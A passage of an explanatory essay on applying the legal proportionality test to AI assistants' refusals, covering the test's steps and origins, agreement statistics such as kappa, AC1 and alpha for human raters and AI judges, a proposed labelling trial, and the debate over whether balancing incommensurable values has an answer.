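# How consistently human raters and AI judges apply multi-step proportionality tests

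## The test, the labels and what counts as consistent

A proportionality test is a sequence of questions that decides whether a restriction on a right or freedom is justified. Constitutional courts in Germany, Canada, Israel and South Africa use it to review laws, and the European Court of Human Rights uses a version of it when individuals complain about their governments. The same questions can be applied to a much smaller restriction, an AI assistant's refusal to answer a request. A human rater or a language model can work through them and record whether the refusal was justified. How much to rely on these records depends a good deal on how consistently raters apply the test, and "consistently" has several meanings.

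### The five steps

In its full form the test has five steps, which a rater takes in order.

| Step | What the rater decides | Kind of judgment |
|---|---|---|
| Legality | Whether a clear, public rule authorises the restriction | Mostly interpretation |
| Legitimate aim | Whether the restriction pursues a permissible purpose | Mostly value |
| Suitability | Whether the restriction helps to achieve that aim | Mostly fact |
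| Necessity | Whether a less restrictive measure would achieve the aim equally well | Mostly fact |
| Balancing | Whether what the restriction gains justifies what it costs | Mostly value |

The division into fact and value follows *Facts, Preferences, and Doctrine* (2016), an experiment with 331 lawyers and legal academics. The paper's list of stages omits legality, which mostly involves reading a text, though how precise a rule must be is a question of degree. Lawyers also call balancing "proportionality in the strict sense", and they disagree about whether the things being balanced can be compared on a common scale.

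*Proportionality in Constitutional Law* (Schlink, 2012) uses a story about two neighbours in the mountains to show how the last three steps differ. On a snowy night, John takes Frank's four-wheel-drive car without asking because his pregnant wife's water has broken and she must get to hospital. Frank had planned to use the car to collect his elderly mother in the morning. She waits two hours in the cold and gets frostbite, but recovers. On these facts, John has a decent case. If he had taken a helicopter that he did not know how to land, he would have failed at suitability. If his own car could have handled the snow, he would have failed at necessity, and if Frank's mother had been the one in mortal danger, he would have failed at balancing.

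A rater moves to the next step only if the restriction passed the previous one. Grimm (2007), in *Proportionality in Canadian and German Constitutional Jurisprudence*, argues that following this order matters because when judges run the steps together, considerations enter without control and the result becomes more arbitrary and less predictable. Grimm sat on Germany's Federal Constitutional Court, so this is an informed opinion, but he offers no measurements to support it.

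### Where the steps come from

The last three steps grew out of police law. An old Prussian statute gave the police little instruction beyond doing what was necessary against dangers to public safety and order. In the late nineteenth century, the Prussian administrative courts began to limit this power by requiring that a police measure work and that the police choose the mildest of the equally effective measures. In some cases, Grimm reports, the courts also asked whether the intrusion was in proper balance with the goal.

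The Federal Constitutional Court extended this to legislation in the 1950s. In its Pharmacy Case of 1958, it struck down a limit on the number of pharmacies in each district because rules on storing and selling medicines could have protected patients while restricting the freedom to practise a profession less. By 1963 the court was applying the test to every fundamental freedom. It did not at first explain why the constitution required such a test, and scholars know almost nothing about how the three-part version arose. *The Spread and Origins of the German Proportionality Doctrine* (Taylor, 2023) suggests, on circumstantial evidence, that the judge Gerhard Leibholz may have had the leading role.

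Two treaties explicitly require legality and a legitimate aim. Article 10(2) of the European Convention on Human Rights permits restrictions on expression that are "prescribed by law" and "necessary in a democratic society" for listed interests such as public safety, the prevention of crime and the rights of others. Article 19(3) of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights is similar, with a shorter list of grounds. Most of the remaining requirements come from the word "necessary". UNODC, the United Nations drugs and crime office, teaches, citing a 1979 European judgment, that it means more than "useful", "reasonable" or "desirable". For the Covenant, the UN Human Rights Committee's *General comment No. 34* (2011) requires a restriction to be appropriate to its protective function, the least intrusive instrument that might achieve it, and proportionate to the interest at stake.

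Courts do not separate the steps as cleanly as the table does. Habernal, Faber and colleagues (2023), in *Mining Legal Arguments in Court Decisions*, had law students label the arguments in 373 decisions of the European Court of Human Rights. They put necessity and balancing in a single category because that court does not strictly separate them. Only 25 of about 15,200 labelled passages concerned suitability, compared with 1,958 in the shared category, so raters have few examples from this court to show them what a good suitability argument looks like. Most of these cases concerned private and family life, so judgments on expression might look different.

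### Preference labels and AI judges

Companies that build AI assistants often have the assistant write two replies to the same request and ask a rater which is better. The rater's recorded choice is called a preference label. Developers can use large collections of these labels to train the assistant, typically by training a second model to predict raters' choices and then using it to score new replies. They also use labels to evaluate a finished assistant, counting a new version as progress if raters prefer its replies to the old version's more often than not.

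A preference label records only a rater's choice between A and B, so the reasons are lost unless someone records them separately. A rater who gives only an overall verdict makes a holistic judgment. In a split judgment, the answer to each step is recorded separately and the verdict follows from those answers.

An AI judge is a language model that grades or compares replies in place of a human rater. It receives the request, the replies and written instructions, and returns a choice or a score. In *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?*, Raina, Chalkidis and colleagues (2026) used three AI judges (GPT-5.5, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7) alongside three senior law students. The students and AI judges followed the same protocol to grade another model's analyses of freedom-of-expression cases step by step, with the European Court's own reasoning as a reference.

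The law does not settle whether a proportionality test for AI assistants should keep the steps before balancing. Both treaties bind states, whereas an AI company and its user are private parties. Petersen (2020), in *Alexy and the “German” Model of Proportionality*, reports legal scholar Stephen Gardbaum's finding that courts usually go straight to balancing when private parties' rights collide, and keep the earlier steps for government action. A labelling scheme with all five steps therefore treats the company more like a state than a court probably would. A practical reason to use all five anyway is that the earlier steps contain the factual questions, which evidence might settle.

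### One refusal, taken through the steps

A user who says she is a teacher asks an assistant how a banned extremist group recruits teenagers. Reply A refuses. Reply B explains the group's methods and the warning signs without reproducing propaganda. The refusal affects a recognised freedom, because Article 19 protects seeking and receiving information as well as imparting it. In this example, the company's published policy also forbids "assisting extremist organisations".

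Careful raters already disagree about legality. One reads the policy as covering any account of recruitment methods, since a recruiter could use it too. Another thinks that explaining the methods to a teacher assists only the teacher. On the second reading, no rule authorises the refusal, so the test ends there with a verdict against reply A. The UN Human Rights Committee expects a law to be precise enough for people to regulate their conduct by it, and not to give unfettered discretion to those who apply it. A policy that said only "no extremism" would probably fail that standard, and UNODC gives unspecific references to "extremism" as an example of law that is not clear enough. The raters here disagree about one word, so better drafting would remove most of the problem.

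At the legitimate aim step, both raters will probably let the refusal pass. Courts nearly always let laws pass here. Grimm found that hardly any law fails this step in Germany, where "legitimate" means only that the constitution does not forbid the purpose, and almost none in Canada, where the official standard is a "pressing and substantial" concern. But if the raters word the aim differently, they can agree at this step and still answer different questions at every later one. For example, "keeping recruitment techniques away from recruiters" and "protecting teenagers from recruitment" both pass. Refusing a teacher might serve the narrower aim a little but might well work against the broader one, because a teacher who knows the warning signs can protect her pupils.

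Suitability looks like a question of fact, and the German standard is lenient, since even a slight contribution to the aim is enough. Grimm's example of a law that failed required falconers to pass a shooting test, although falconers do not hunt with guns. One rater reasons that some people who claim to be teachers are lying, and that denying them a handy summary contributes enough. Another replies that newspapers and prevention leaflets carry the same information, so the refusal keeps nothing from anyone. Neither has data, so the answer depends on who carries the burden of proof. Schlink describes courts shifting that burden according to how much freedom is at stake and how important the goal is. The Human Rights Committee puts it on the state, which has to show a direct and immediate connection between the expression and the threat. Two raters with identical beliefs about recruiters will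 still give opposite answers if one wants the company to prove that refusing helps and the other wants the teacher to prove that it does not. A labelling guideline could settle this with one sentence saying who carries the burden.

At the necessity step, raters compare the refusal with reply B, the obvious milder measure. The refusal fails if reply B protects teenagers "equally well", which it does if it gives a recruiter nothing he doesn't already have. If a clear description of the methods gives even marginal help to the wrong reader, reply B is slightly less protective and the refusal passes. Grimm notes the same difficulty in court, where finding a less intrusive means is usually easy but finding out whether it would have the same effect is much harder. Raters may also have different alternatives in mind. One might think of an answer that lists the warning signs but leaves out the methods,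 and fail the refusal on that ground even after deciding that reply B is too risky. Telling raters to consider only the two replies they are given would make their answers more comparable but narrow the question.

A rater who reaches balancing has accepted that the refusal protects somewhat better than reply B, and must now decide whether that extra protection is worth the teacher's loss. Grimm lists what a German court considers: how deeply the measure cuts into the right, how serious the danger is, how likely it is to materialise, and how much protection the measure adds. Some of these questions are still factual. The likelihood of harm depends partly on whether the user is a teacher, so a rater who believes her will put it lower than one who does not. But raters who agree on all the probabilities can still disagree about how many teachers it is acceptable to turn away to hinder one recruiter.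 The Human Rights Committee warns that counter-terrorism measures must avoid excessive restrictions on access to information, which favours the teacher, but it does not specify how much weight her loss should carry.

Because the test stops at the first failure, raters can reach the same verdict for different reasons. Suppose one rater fails the refusal at legality and another fails it at balancing. Their preference labels match because both prefer reply B, but the first rater has left every step after legality blank, so their judgments on those steps can't be compared. If the company then rewrites its policy to mention recruitment methods explicitly, the first rater may switch to reply A while the second still prefers reply B.

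### Four kinds of consistency

Consistency most commonly means agreement between raters. Several people, or several AI judges, label the teacher's request independently, and the analyst counts how often their labels match, preferably correcting for matches expected by chance.

A single rater can also be inconsistent over time. She might prefer reply B in March and, having forgotten the case, reply A in June. Agreement between raters is not a reliable measure of this, because two raters can each be perfectly stable and still never agree. For example, one may always believe users who say they are teachers, while the other never does.

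Consistency under rewording means reaching the same verdict when only the presentation of the facts changes. The teacher might write "get hold of kids" instead of "recruit teenagers", or reply B might appear on the left of the screen instead of the right. If the verdict flips, the rater or AI judge has responded to something irrelevant. Raina and colleagues took the usual precaution of randomising the display order of the two analyses that their raters saw together, but they warn that seeing two side by side may itself have shifted the scores.

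Consistency across like cases is harder to define, because someone has to decide which cases are alike. A youth worker who asks the same question about the same group seems to deserve the same treatment as the teacher. So does a teacher who asks about a banned group with the opposite politics, provided the two groups are about equally dangerous. A user who asks for recruitment messages ready to send to teenagers does not, and a rater who treated that request like the teacher's would be misapplying the test. *Facts, Preferences, and Doctrine* hypothesizes that a restriction should look more proportionate as it contributes more to a worthy goal, and as it infringes rights less. Verdicts are consistent in this sense if they stay the same when nothing relevant changes and shift in the expected direction when something relevant does.

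### Reliability and validity

All four kinds of consistency concern reliability, which is how closely repeated or independent judgments of the same case agree. The last kind also counts cases as the same if they are alike in every way that matters. Reliability is separate from validity, which is how well a judgment captures what it is meant to capture.

Raina and colleagues' experiment shows that AI judges can agree with one another without agreeing closely with human raters. Three law students and three AI judges scored, from one to five, how thoroughly a model had carried out each step of the legal analysis. The AI judges agreed with one another considerably more than the students did, with a chance-corrected agreement of 0.41 against 0.09. Yet each judge's scores correlated only weakly with the students' average, between 0.16 and 0.33. The paper concludes that the judges were reliable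 but not a valid substitute for human evaluation, and that they probably shared a scoring pattern of their own.

That conclusion is reasonable but a little stronger than the numbers support. The students' coefficient is low partly because nearly all their scores were near the top of the scale; their scores were within one point of each other 87% of the time. An average of three such raters is also a noisy measure, which would lower the correlation for even an excellent AI judge. On the coarser question of which prompts produced the most thorough analyses, the AI judges and students ranked the three prompts in the same order. The AI judges may therefore have been valid enough for comparing prompts but not for grading individual cases, so anyone claiming validity has to specify the use.

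The students and the judges could at least read the European Court's own reasoning, but no court has ruled on the teacher's question. If a panel preferred refusal whenever a request named a banned group, its labels could be consistent with each other and with those of every other panel that did the same. Showing that those labels were wrong would require some other standard for when a refusal is justified.

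## Measuring agreement and comparing labelling schemes

Measuring agreement requires only two or more sets of answers to the same requests, without an outside standard. But the usual measures can give very different results for the same answers, and a test that stops at the first failed step leaves many answers blank.

### Raw agreement and kappa

Raw agreement is the share of requests on which raters give the same answer. It is easy to understand, but it includes matches that would have happened anyway. Two raters who never read the requests and answered "justified" at random nine times out of ten would still match on about 82% of them. Chance-corrected measures subtract this expected agreement, then divide by the largest improvement on chance that was possible:

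kappa = (observed − expected) / (1 − expected)

Perfect agreement gives 1, agreement no better than chance gives 0, and raters who match less often than chance get a negative value.

Cohen's kappa measures agreement between only two raters, who must both have labelled every request. It calculates expected agreement from each rater's own answer rates. Fleiss' kappa handles more raters if every request gets the same number of labels. *Measuring agreement among several raters* (Moons and Vandervieren, 2025) explains that observed agreement is then the share of rater pairs whose labels match. If two of three raters call a refusal justified and the third does not, one of the three pairs matches. Expected agreement comes from the pooled answer rates of all the raters.

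Krippendorff's alpha is 1 − (observed disagreement / expected disagreement), which is the kappa formula rearranged. It suits data in which some raters have skipped requests, and it can treat a 4 and a 5 on a five-point scale as closer than a 1 and a 5. When the answers are yes-or-no and none are missing, it is almost identical to Fleiss' kappa unless the sample is tiny.

Pooling the two raters' answer rates changes the agreement score when one rater is stricter than the other. Suppose one rater passes 90 refusals out of 100, and the other passes only 70 of those 90 and fails everything else. They match on 80. Cohen's kappa is 0.41 but the pooled version is 0.38, because Cohen's uses each rater's own pass rate, which lowers the number of matches expected by chance. A labelling team usually wants its raters to be equally strict, so the pooled measures suit it slightly better.

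### The same 90%, with kappa at 0.44 or 0.80

Suppose two raters label the same 100 refusals. They both call 85 justified and 5 not justified. They disagree on the other 10, where one rater answers "justified" on five and the other rater on the other five. Raw agreement is 90%. Each rater answered "justified" 90 times, so by chance they would both say "justified" on 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of refusals and both say "not justified" on 0.1 × 0.1 = 1%. Expected agreement is therefore 0.82, and kappa is (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.44.

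Another pair of raters labels a different set of 100 items. They agree that 45 are justified and 45 are not, and they disagree on the other 10, with each rater again calling 5 of those justified. Raw agreement is still 90%, but each rater answered "justified" half the time, so the agreement expected by chance is only 0.50 and kappa is (0.90 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.80.

The lower figure reflects real disagreement about which refusals were unjustified. When nearly every answer is "justified", raters can agree very often without being able to recognise an unjustified refusal. In the first set, at least one rater objected to 15 refusals, and both objected to only 5 of those. In the second set, at least one objected to 55, and both objected to 45 of those.

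Skewed answers also make kappa more sensitive to small changes in the labels. If the first pair had agreed that two of their ten disputed refusals were unjustified (one from each direction), kappa would have risen from 0.44 to 0.59. The same change in the second set would have raised it from 0.80 to 0.84.

This happens regularly in real labelling projects. On one question in *SQuARe* (2023), a project that labelled sensitive questions and possible replies to them, all annotators agreed in 98% of cases, yet alpha was 0.13. The same effect partly explains the low corrected agreement among Raina and colleagues' law students. Even moderate skew can produce it. The calculations in *High Agreement and High Prevalence*, which assume two raters who are equally accurate on both kinds of case, show that the effect becomes visible once one answer fits more than about 60% of cases.

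Answers at some steps of a proportionality test will be heavily skewed. If raters pass every refusal at the legitimate aim step, observed and expected agreement are both 1, so kappa is zero divided by zero and therefore undefined. Moons and Vandervieren point out that an answer everyone always gives also adds nothing to their own combined kappa, although intuitively it should count in the raters' favour.

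### What to report when answers are skewed

Statisticians disagree about whether kappa is at fault here, a dispute Moons and Vandervieren summarise. Kilem Gwet objects that kappa estimates chance agreement from all the ratings, as though raters had made every one at random, which is plainly false. Helena Kraemer and colleagues reply that high reliability is hard to show with any measure when the cases are nearly all alike. On their view, a low kappa correctly reflects how little opportunity raters had in that sample to show they could tell cases apart.

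Gwet's alternative, AC1, keeps the formula but calculates chance agreement differently. For yes-or-no answers, chance agreement becomes 2 × p × (1 − p), where p is the pooled share of "justified" answers. In the first set this is 0.18, so AC1 is (0.90 − 0.18) / 0.82 = 0.88. A third option is to fix chance agreement in advance at one divided by the number of possible answers.

| | Mostly "justified" | Evenly split |
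|---|---|---|
| Both say "justified" | 85 | 45 |
| Both say "not justified" | 5 | 45 |
| Raters disagree | 10 | 10 |
| Raw agreement | 90% | 90% |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.44 | 0.80 |
| AC1 | 0.88 | 0.80 |
| Kappa with chance fixed at one half | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| "Not justified" answers that the other rater shared | 50% | 90% |

The choice of agreement coefficient can change the apparent quality of a dataset. In *An Information Retrieval Approach to Building Datasets for Hate Speech Detection*, Rahman, Murthy and colleagues (2021) had three crowd workers label each of 4,999 tweets as hateful or not. Raw agreement was 72%, Fleiss' kappa was 0.16 and AC1 was 0.58. These figures imply that the agreement expected by chance was about 67% under kappa and 33% under AC1.

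Many researchers now prefer AC1. *Condition-Gated Reasoning for Context-Dependent Biomedical Question Answering* (2026), for example, reports AC1 for its medical question set on the grounds that kappa and alpha are unreliable when answers are very skewed. For refusal labels, however, Kraemer's side has the better argument, because the purpose of labelling refusals is largely to find the unjustified ones. AC1 is higher for the first pair of raters than for the second, even though the first pair share only half of their "not justified" answers.

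Fixing the level of chance agreement in advance has a similar weakness. It is reasonable for *UrduMMLU* (2026), where annotators answered four-option exam questions and matched on 14,459 of 16,070. Setting chance agreement at 25% turns their 90% agreement into a chance-corrected score of 0.87, which is fair if the correct answers are spread evenly over the four options. It is less reasonable for rare labels. *Placing M-Phasis on the Plurality of Hate* (Ruiter, Reiners and colleagues, 2022) uses a fixed-chance kappa for yes-or-no decisions about features of online comments, and reports values from 0.77 to 1. But two raters who each ticked a feature at random in 2% of comments would match 96% of the time and score 0.92. High values on the rarer features are therefore weak evidence that annotators could recognise them.

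The last row of the table shows specific agreement, which may be the most useful single figure for deciding whether to trust "not justified" labels. In the first set, the raters gave 20 "not justified" answers between them, and 10 of these matched the other rater's answer. *Locally Sound, Globally Insufficient* (2026), a study in which annotators checked AI models' reasoning step by step, reports specific agreement for the rarer label alongside alpha. Publishing the full two-by-two table lets readers calculate whichever coefficient they prefer.

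### Sampling error

With 100 requests, raw agreement of 90% has a standard error of 3 percentage points, because √(0.9 × 0.1 / 100) = 0.03. A simple approximation for kappa's standard error treats expected agreement as known and divides 0.03 by (1 − expected agreement). This gives 0.03 / 0.50 = 0.06 for the evenly split set and 0.03 / 0.18, or about 0.17, for the skewed set. The 95% interval around the skewed set's kappa of 0.44 therefore runs from roughly 0.12 to 0.77, which is too wide to reliably distinguish poor raters from good ones.

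Published figures of this size deserve the same caution. In *Interface-Induced Trajectory Censoring* (2026), two annotators reached a kappa of 0.74 on 97 items, with an interval from 0.60 to 0.87. The researchers calculated the interval by bootstrapping, which means drawing thousands of random samples from the labelled items, with replacement, and recalculating kappa each time. If a dataset contains several judgments about the same request, whole requests should be resampled. *Locally Sound, Globally Insufficient* did this by keeping each question's three responses and all their steps together. Treating every step as independent would make the interval too narrow.

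### Thresholds

Most researchers interpret kappa with a scale that Landis and Koch published in 1977. Values up to 0.20 count as slight agreement, up to 0.40 as fair, up to 0.60 as moderate, up to 0.80 as substantial, and anything higher as almost perfect. Moons and Vandervieren count over 92,000 citations of the scale, but no evidence supports its cut-offs, which Landis and Koch based on their personal experience with Cohen's kappa. *Homogeneity score test of AC1 statistics and estimation of common AC1* notes that Landis and Koch acknowledged the scale was arbitrary. Content analysts often follow Krippendorff's stricter convention of relying on data with an alpha of at least 0.80 and drawing only tentative conclusions between 0.667 and 0.80.

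These scales don't account for sampling error. In an example from Moons and Vandervieren, three teachers mark six students' answers to an exam question with a kappa of 0.69, which counts as "substantial". Only 89% of bootstrap samples reached that band, and the highest band that at least 95% of them reached was "fair". The scales also don't account for how hard the cases are. When the *SQuARe* annotators went through several rounds on the ambiguous cases, alpha fell from 0.51 to 0.28. A team that meets a threshold on routine refusals may therefore not meet it on difficult ones.

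Applying the Landis and Koch labels for kappa to AC1 is a further mistake, because AC1 usually comes out higher on skewed data. In *A comparison of Cohen's Kappa and Gwet's AC1*, one pair of clinicians diagnosing schizoid personality disorder had a kappa of 0.57 ("moderate") and an AC1 of 0.76 ("substantial"). *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies* therefore advises against using these labels for AC1. *Inter-rater reliability of stress signatures in exfoliated primary dentition* found no established thresholds for AC1 and reported both coefficients.

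The level of agreement required should probably depend on how the labels will be used. In the skewed set, a second rater would contradict half of the first rater's "not justified" answers. That may be tolerable for estimating how often an assistant wrongly refuses across thousands of requests, provided the errors don't all run in one direction. But such labels would be a poor basis for deciding whether a particular refusal was wrong.

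### When raters stop at different steps

Agreement on a single step is harder to measure, because a rater answers a step only if the refusal passed all the earlier ones. Labelling software is often designed to work this way. *Easy, Reproducible and Quality-Controlled Data Collection with Crowdaq* (2020) describes a tool that opens a question only after certain answers to earlier ones, so that annotators can't answer questions that don't apply. As a result, agreement on a later step covers only the requests for which both raters reached that step.

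Suppose two raters label 100 refusals. Both reach the balancing step on 60 of them and agree on 54 of those. Only one rater reaches it on another 15, and neither does on the remaining 25. Agreement on balancing is 90% across the 60 refusals where both reached that step, but which refusals were included depended on the raters' own earlier answers. If both had answered the balancing question for the other 40, overall agreement could have been anywhere from 54% to 94%.

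This selection can raise or lower measured agreement on the later steps. Requests that divide raters early on are often confusing in general, so leaving them out raises it. However, the earlier steps also filter out refusals that plainly fail, so the ones that reach balancing may be harder to judge. Agreement on balancing can also change when nobody judges balancing differently. For example, if a company clarifies a vague policy and more refusals then pass legality, agreement on balancing might drop because harder requests now reach that step.

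Levi, Rappoport and Shenhav (2022), in *A Decomposition-Based Approach for Evaluating and Analyzing Inter-Annotator Disagreement*, show how large the effect can be. Pairs of annotators marked 2,209 news sentences for three elements of a plot, with an average kappa of 0.71. The average rose to 0.83 when the researchers discarded the sentences on which annotators disagreed about whether there was any plot at all. They take this to mean that agreeing on the elements is easier once annotators agree that there is a plot. That may be true, but some of the rise is automatic, because every discarded sentence contained a disagreement about at least one element, while sentences that both annotators left blank stayed in and counted as matches on all three.

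In *Automatic Evaluation of Mental Health Stigma in Online Communication* (Baes, Kang and colleagues, 2026), annotators first decided whether a text stigmatised people with a mental illness, and classified the type of stigma only if it did. Agreement, measured by AC1, was 0.40 for the first decision and 0.82 for the type of stigma, but the second figure covers only texts that every annotator had judged stigmatising. The researchers warn that this set was small, and that some labels were so rare that annotators could easily agree they were absent.

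Moons and Vandervieren's version of Fleiss' kappa partly accounts for steps that some raters never reach. At each step it counts only the raters who could have answered, and it weights the step by how often raters had that opportunity. In their exam example, teachers could tick the fourth feedback item on only 10 of 18 occasions, so its kappa of −0.24 gets a weight of 0.56 in the total. The weighting limits how much a rarely reached step can lower the overall figure, but the answers that raters never gave are still missing.

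### Filling in the blanks

The most direct remedy is to have everyone answer every step, so that each step has a full set of answers. A rater who thinks that no rule covers the teacher's request would record a failure at legality, then assume that a rule does cover it and continue. This takes longer, and the guideline has to spell out what to assume. A rater who has just decided that refusing protects nobody can't weigh the protection against the teacher's loss unless the guideline tells her to assume that refusing protects someone. Even then, her answer is about a hypothetical case, and she may reject the refusal again just because she has already rejected it.

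An easier remedy is to record "not reached" as an answer. In the example above, the 25 requests on which neither rater reached balancing then count as matches, and the 15 on which only one rater reached it count as mismatches, so agreement is (54 + 25) / 100 = 79%. This uses all 100 requests, but it mixes agreement about balancing with agreement about earlier steps. It also counts one disagreement several times. If one rater fails the teacher's refusal at legality and another fails it at balancing, their records differ at all five steps.

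For comparing steps, it is worth the extra work to have raters answer every step. A team that can't do this for every request could do it for a random fifth and let raters stop early on the rest. For a routine quality check, it may be enough to record the first step at which each refusal failed, which counts each disagreement once. Either way, each step's agreement figure should include the number of requests it is based on. In *Locally Sound, Globally Insufficient*, agreement on why a reasoning step failed is based on the 910 steps that both annotators had called unsound. Step figures also can't replace the overall result. In the same study, raw agreement on the individual yes-or-no labels was at least 95%, but nearly a third of responses had at least one disagreement.

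### A trial of split against holistic judgment

A fairly simple trial could settle whether giving a separate answer for each step makes verdicts more consistent. The organisers would collect a set of refusals and randomly assign raters to give either a holistic or a split judgment on all of them. Both groups would read the same guideline, including its definitions of the five steps and its rule about who carries the burden of proof, so that only the answer form differed. Each rater should use only one form, since someone who has just worked through the steps on paper will probably keep doing so in her head.

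Identical guidelines matter because instructions alone can change labels. When Baes and colleagues added a definition, examples and their annotators' decision rules to the prompt for Claude Sonnet 4.6, the share of stigmatising texts it caught fell from 66% to 36%, while its overall accuracy rose from 67% to 78%. If only the split group saw detailed rules, nobody could tell whether the rules or the splitting had changed the labels.

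The trial needs many raters as well as many requests, because with only three raters in each group, one unusual person could decide the result. Baes and colleagues replaced one of three annotators between two rounds, and the share of texts on which all three agreed fell from 62% to 39%. The two who stayed agreed with each other about equally often in both rounds (68% and 69%), so the change of annotator probably explains most of the drop, although the texts had changed too.

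The number of requests the trial needs depends heavily on how skewed the answers are. By the approximation above, and treating the two groups as independent with two labels per request in each, a margin of error of 0.10 on the difference between two kappas takes about 290 requests if answers are evenly split and about 2,200 if nine in ten are "justified". Sample sizes from studies with a simpler aim don't apply here. For example, *Intra and Inter-Rater Variability in the Interpretation of White Blood Cell Scintigraphy* used 59 cases, a number calculated for testing a single kappa against 0.50. The organisers could reduce the number of requests needed by including more refusals that look doubtful, as long as they also report results for the mix that occurs in practice.

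Comparing kappas alone could also make one scheme look more consistent than the other when it isn't. A refusal fails the split test if it fails any one step, so the split group may well answer "not justified" more often. If the holistic group's answers looked like the skewed set and the split group's like the even one, kappa would rise from 0.44 to 0.80 even though raters disagreed equally often in both groups. The organisers should therefore also compare raw and specific agreement, and publish each group's answer rates.

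A second round some weeks later, with a sample of the same requests in a new order, would show whether raters agree with themselves. Other requests should appear twice in different words, far enough apart that raters don't notice. A rater who passes every refusal would do perfectly on both checks, so the set also needs pairs in which a relevant fact changes, such as a user asking for an explanation in one version and for ready-to-send recruitment messages in the other. Organisers should show every rater exactly the same text, apart from the deliberate rewording. In *Interface-Induced Trajectory Censoring*, a length limit had cut off some of the text that one annotator read. Kappa rose from 0.74 to 0.97 when only the 62 items that both annotators had seen in identical form were counted, though shorter items may also have been easier to label.

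Split raters could also give an overall verdict at the end, to be checked against the verdict that follows from their answers to the steps. Rahman and colleagues did this with hate speech and found that the two verdicts matched 94.5% of the time. They discarded the 274 tweets where the verdicts differed. Discarding mismatches is sensible when building a dataset, but in a trial it would remove awkward cases from the split group only. The organisers should also record how long each form takes. If a split judgment takes as long as three holistic ones, the fair comparison is with the majority verdict of three holistic raters.

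Finally, the trial needs a validity check, because splitting could make raters agree more closely on wrong answers. A separate panel, with more time and evidence, would judge a random sample of the requests without seeing the labels. Its answers will be most authoritative on the factual steps, suitability and necessity. The sample should include requests on which the raters agreed. In *Interface-Induced Trajectory Censoring*, an adjudicator reviewed only the 15 items without unanimous labels. The other 83 went into the reference set unreviewed, so any error that all the labellers made stayed in. Percentage correct is a poor score for this check because it has the same weakness as raw agreement. Of the 470 texts in Baes and colleagues' benchmark, 383 contained no stigma, so answering "no stigma" every time would have scored 81%, higher than all four large language models they prompted.

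## Whether the weighing step has an answer to agree on

A better-informed panel can correct raters on the factual steps, but it may not be able to correct them on balancing. If nothing settles whether the extra protection is worth the teacher's loss, the panel's answer is only one more opinion, and low agreement at this step isn't the raters' fault. Several legal scholars think this is the normal situation, but for different reasons, and each reason implies that raters will behave differently.

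### The line and the rock

The best-known version of the objection comes from *Bendix Autolite Corp. v. Midwesco Enterprises* (1988), in which the U.S. Supreme Court majority weighed the burden that an Ohio law placed on interstate commerce against Ohio's interest in the law. Justice Antonin Scalia accepted the outcome but not the method. He called the interests "incommensurate" and compared weighing them to "judging whether a particular line is longer than a particular rock is heavy".

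American judges still disagree about whether they should weigh supposedly incommensurable goods at all. The Supreme Court split on this question in a 2023 case about California's restrictions on pork from tightly confined pigs. Jordan (2023), in *Commerce in the Balance*, reports that Justices Gorsuch, Thomas and Barrett took the same side. Gorsuch quoted Scalia's comparison with approval, according to *Against Incommensurability in the Prop 12 Case and Beyond* (2023), while four other justices read some of the Court's earlier decisions as genuine weighing. Incommensurability is also a problem well beyond trade law, and Wright (2025) observes that courts sometimes acknowledge it and sometimes do not discuss it.

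Scalia's image exaggerates the difficulty. In *On Apples and Oranges*, Borowski argues that competing constitutional values are more like apples and oranges, which a shopper can compare by price per pound. He takes this from the legal scholar T. Alexander Aleinikoff, who thought the hard part was finding a scale that doesn't simply express the judges' personal preferences. A labelling guideline could stipulate a scale, for example by declaring that a small risk of harm always outweighs a user's convenience. Raters would then agree more often, but only about what the guideline requires.

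Scalia had a separate worry about judges' power. The blog post *scalia on balancing tests* (2009) quotes his later remark that a constitutional guarantee is worthless if it depends on future judges' assessments of its usefulness. Someone could share that worry and still believe that every weighing has a correct answer, because a judge might ignore that answer. *How to Compare the Length of Lines to the Weight of Stones* (Petersen, 2013) cites Frederick Schauer's suspicion that critics who call balancing irrational really mean that it is unconstrained.

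### No common unit

In *Incommensurability, Proportionality, and Rational Legal Decision-Making*, Veel asks what it means for one value to outweigh another. Critics of balancing doubt that it means anything definite, but they conflate three claims: that the two values share no unit of measurement, that they cannot be compared at all, and that comparison works in clear cases but leaves close ones undetermined.

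The claim about units is almost certainly true, but it gives the least reason to doubt that weighing has an answer. Nobody can say how many units of access to information equal one unit of protection from recruiters, but people often compare things without units. *Proportionality, Comparability, and Parity*, by Ríos Carrillo, gives the example of two clouds that keep changing shape. An observer can't measure either cloud, yet can see that one is the size of a house and the other the size of a car. Similarly, imprisonment plainly restricts liberty more than a curfew does.

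Tsakyrakis, in *Proportionality: An Assault on Human Rights?*, calls proportionality a misguided quest for precision and objectivity. Khosla defends the test against him in *Proportionality as a Standard of Rights Review*. Tsakyrakis's complaint is fair against anyone who presents balancing as measurement, but a rater who says only that the teacher's loss matters more, without saying by how much, isn't claiming much precision.

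A related complaint is that judges don't say what they are comparing the two sides by. Webber (2010), in *Proportionality, Balancing, and the Cult of Constitutional Rights Scholarship*, argues that the vocabulary of weight hides the basis of comparison and that judges should struggle with the moral and political questions directly. The German legal theorist Robert Alexy, the leading defender of balancing, replies that judges compare the two sides by their constitutional importance. Ríos Carrillo accepts this reply but allows that "constitutional importance" may be just a placeholder for whatever matters.

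Webber's complaint is serious for raters but easy to act on. Raters have no constitution to consult, so if their guideline includes the question "which matters more?", one may think of public safety, another of users' rights, and a third of the company's reputation. Naming the criterion won't by itself make raters agree, but without it they may be answering different questions.

### No possible comparison

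Francisco Urbina makes a stronger claim in his book on proportionality. Mathews (2017), in *Book Review*, explains that Urbina finds two accounts of the test, in which judges either maximise the values at stake or engage in open-ended moral reasoning that legal sources don't constrain. Urbina objects to maximising on the grounds that some values differ in kind, so no property combines them. A house, he writes, does not become pretty by being very big. Similarly, the refusal may protect teenagers better and reply B may inform the teacher better, without either being better, or equally good, overall.

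The obvious reply is that some cases are lopsided. In 1997, the German Constitutional Court considered a duty on tobacco manufacturers to print health warnings. Alexy treats the duty as a light interference with the freedom to pursue a profession, and the protection of health as a serious matter. Few people find this comparison difficult, even though commerce and health are very different values.

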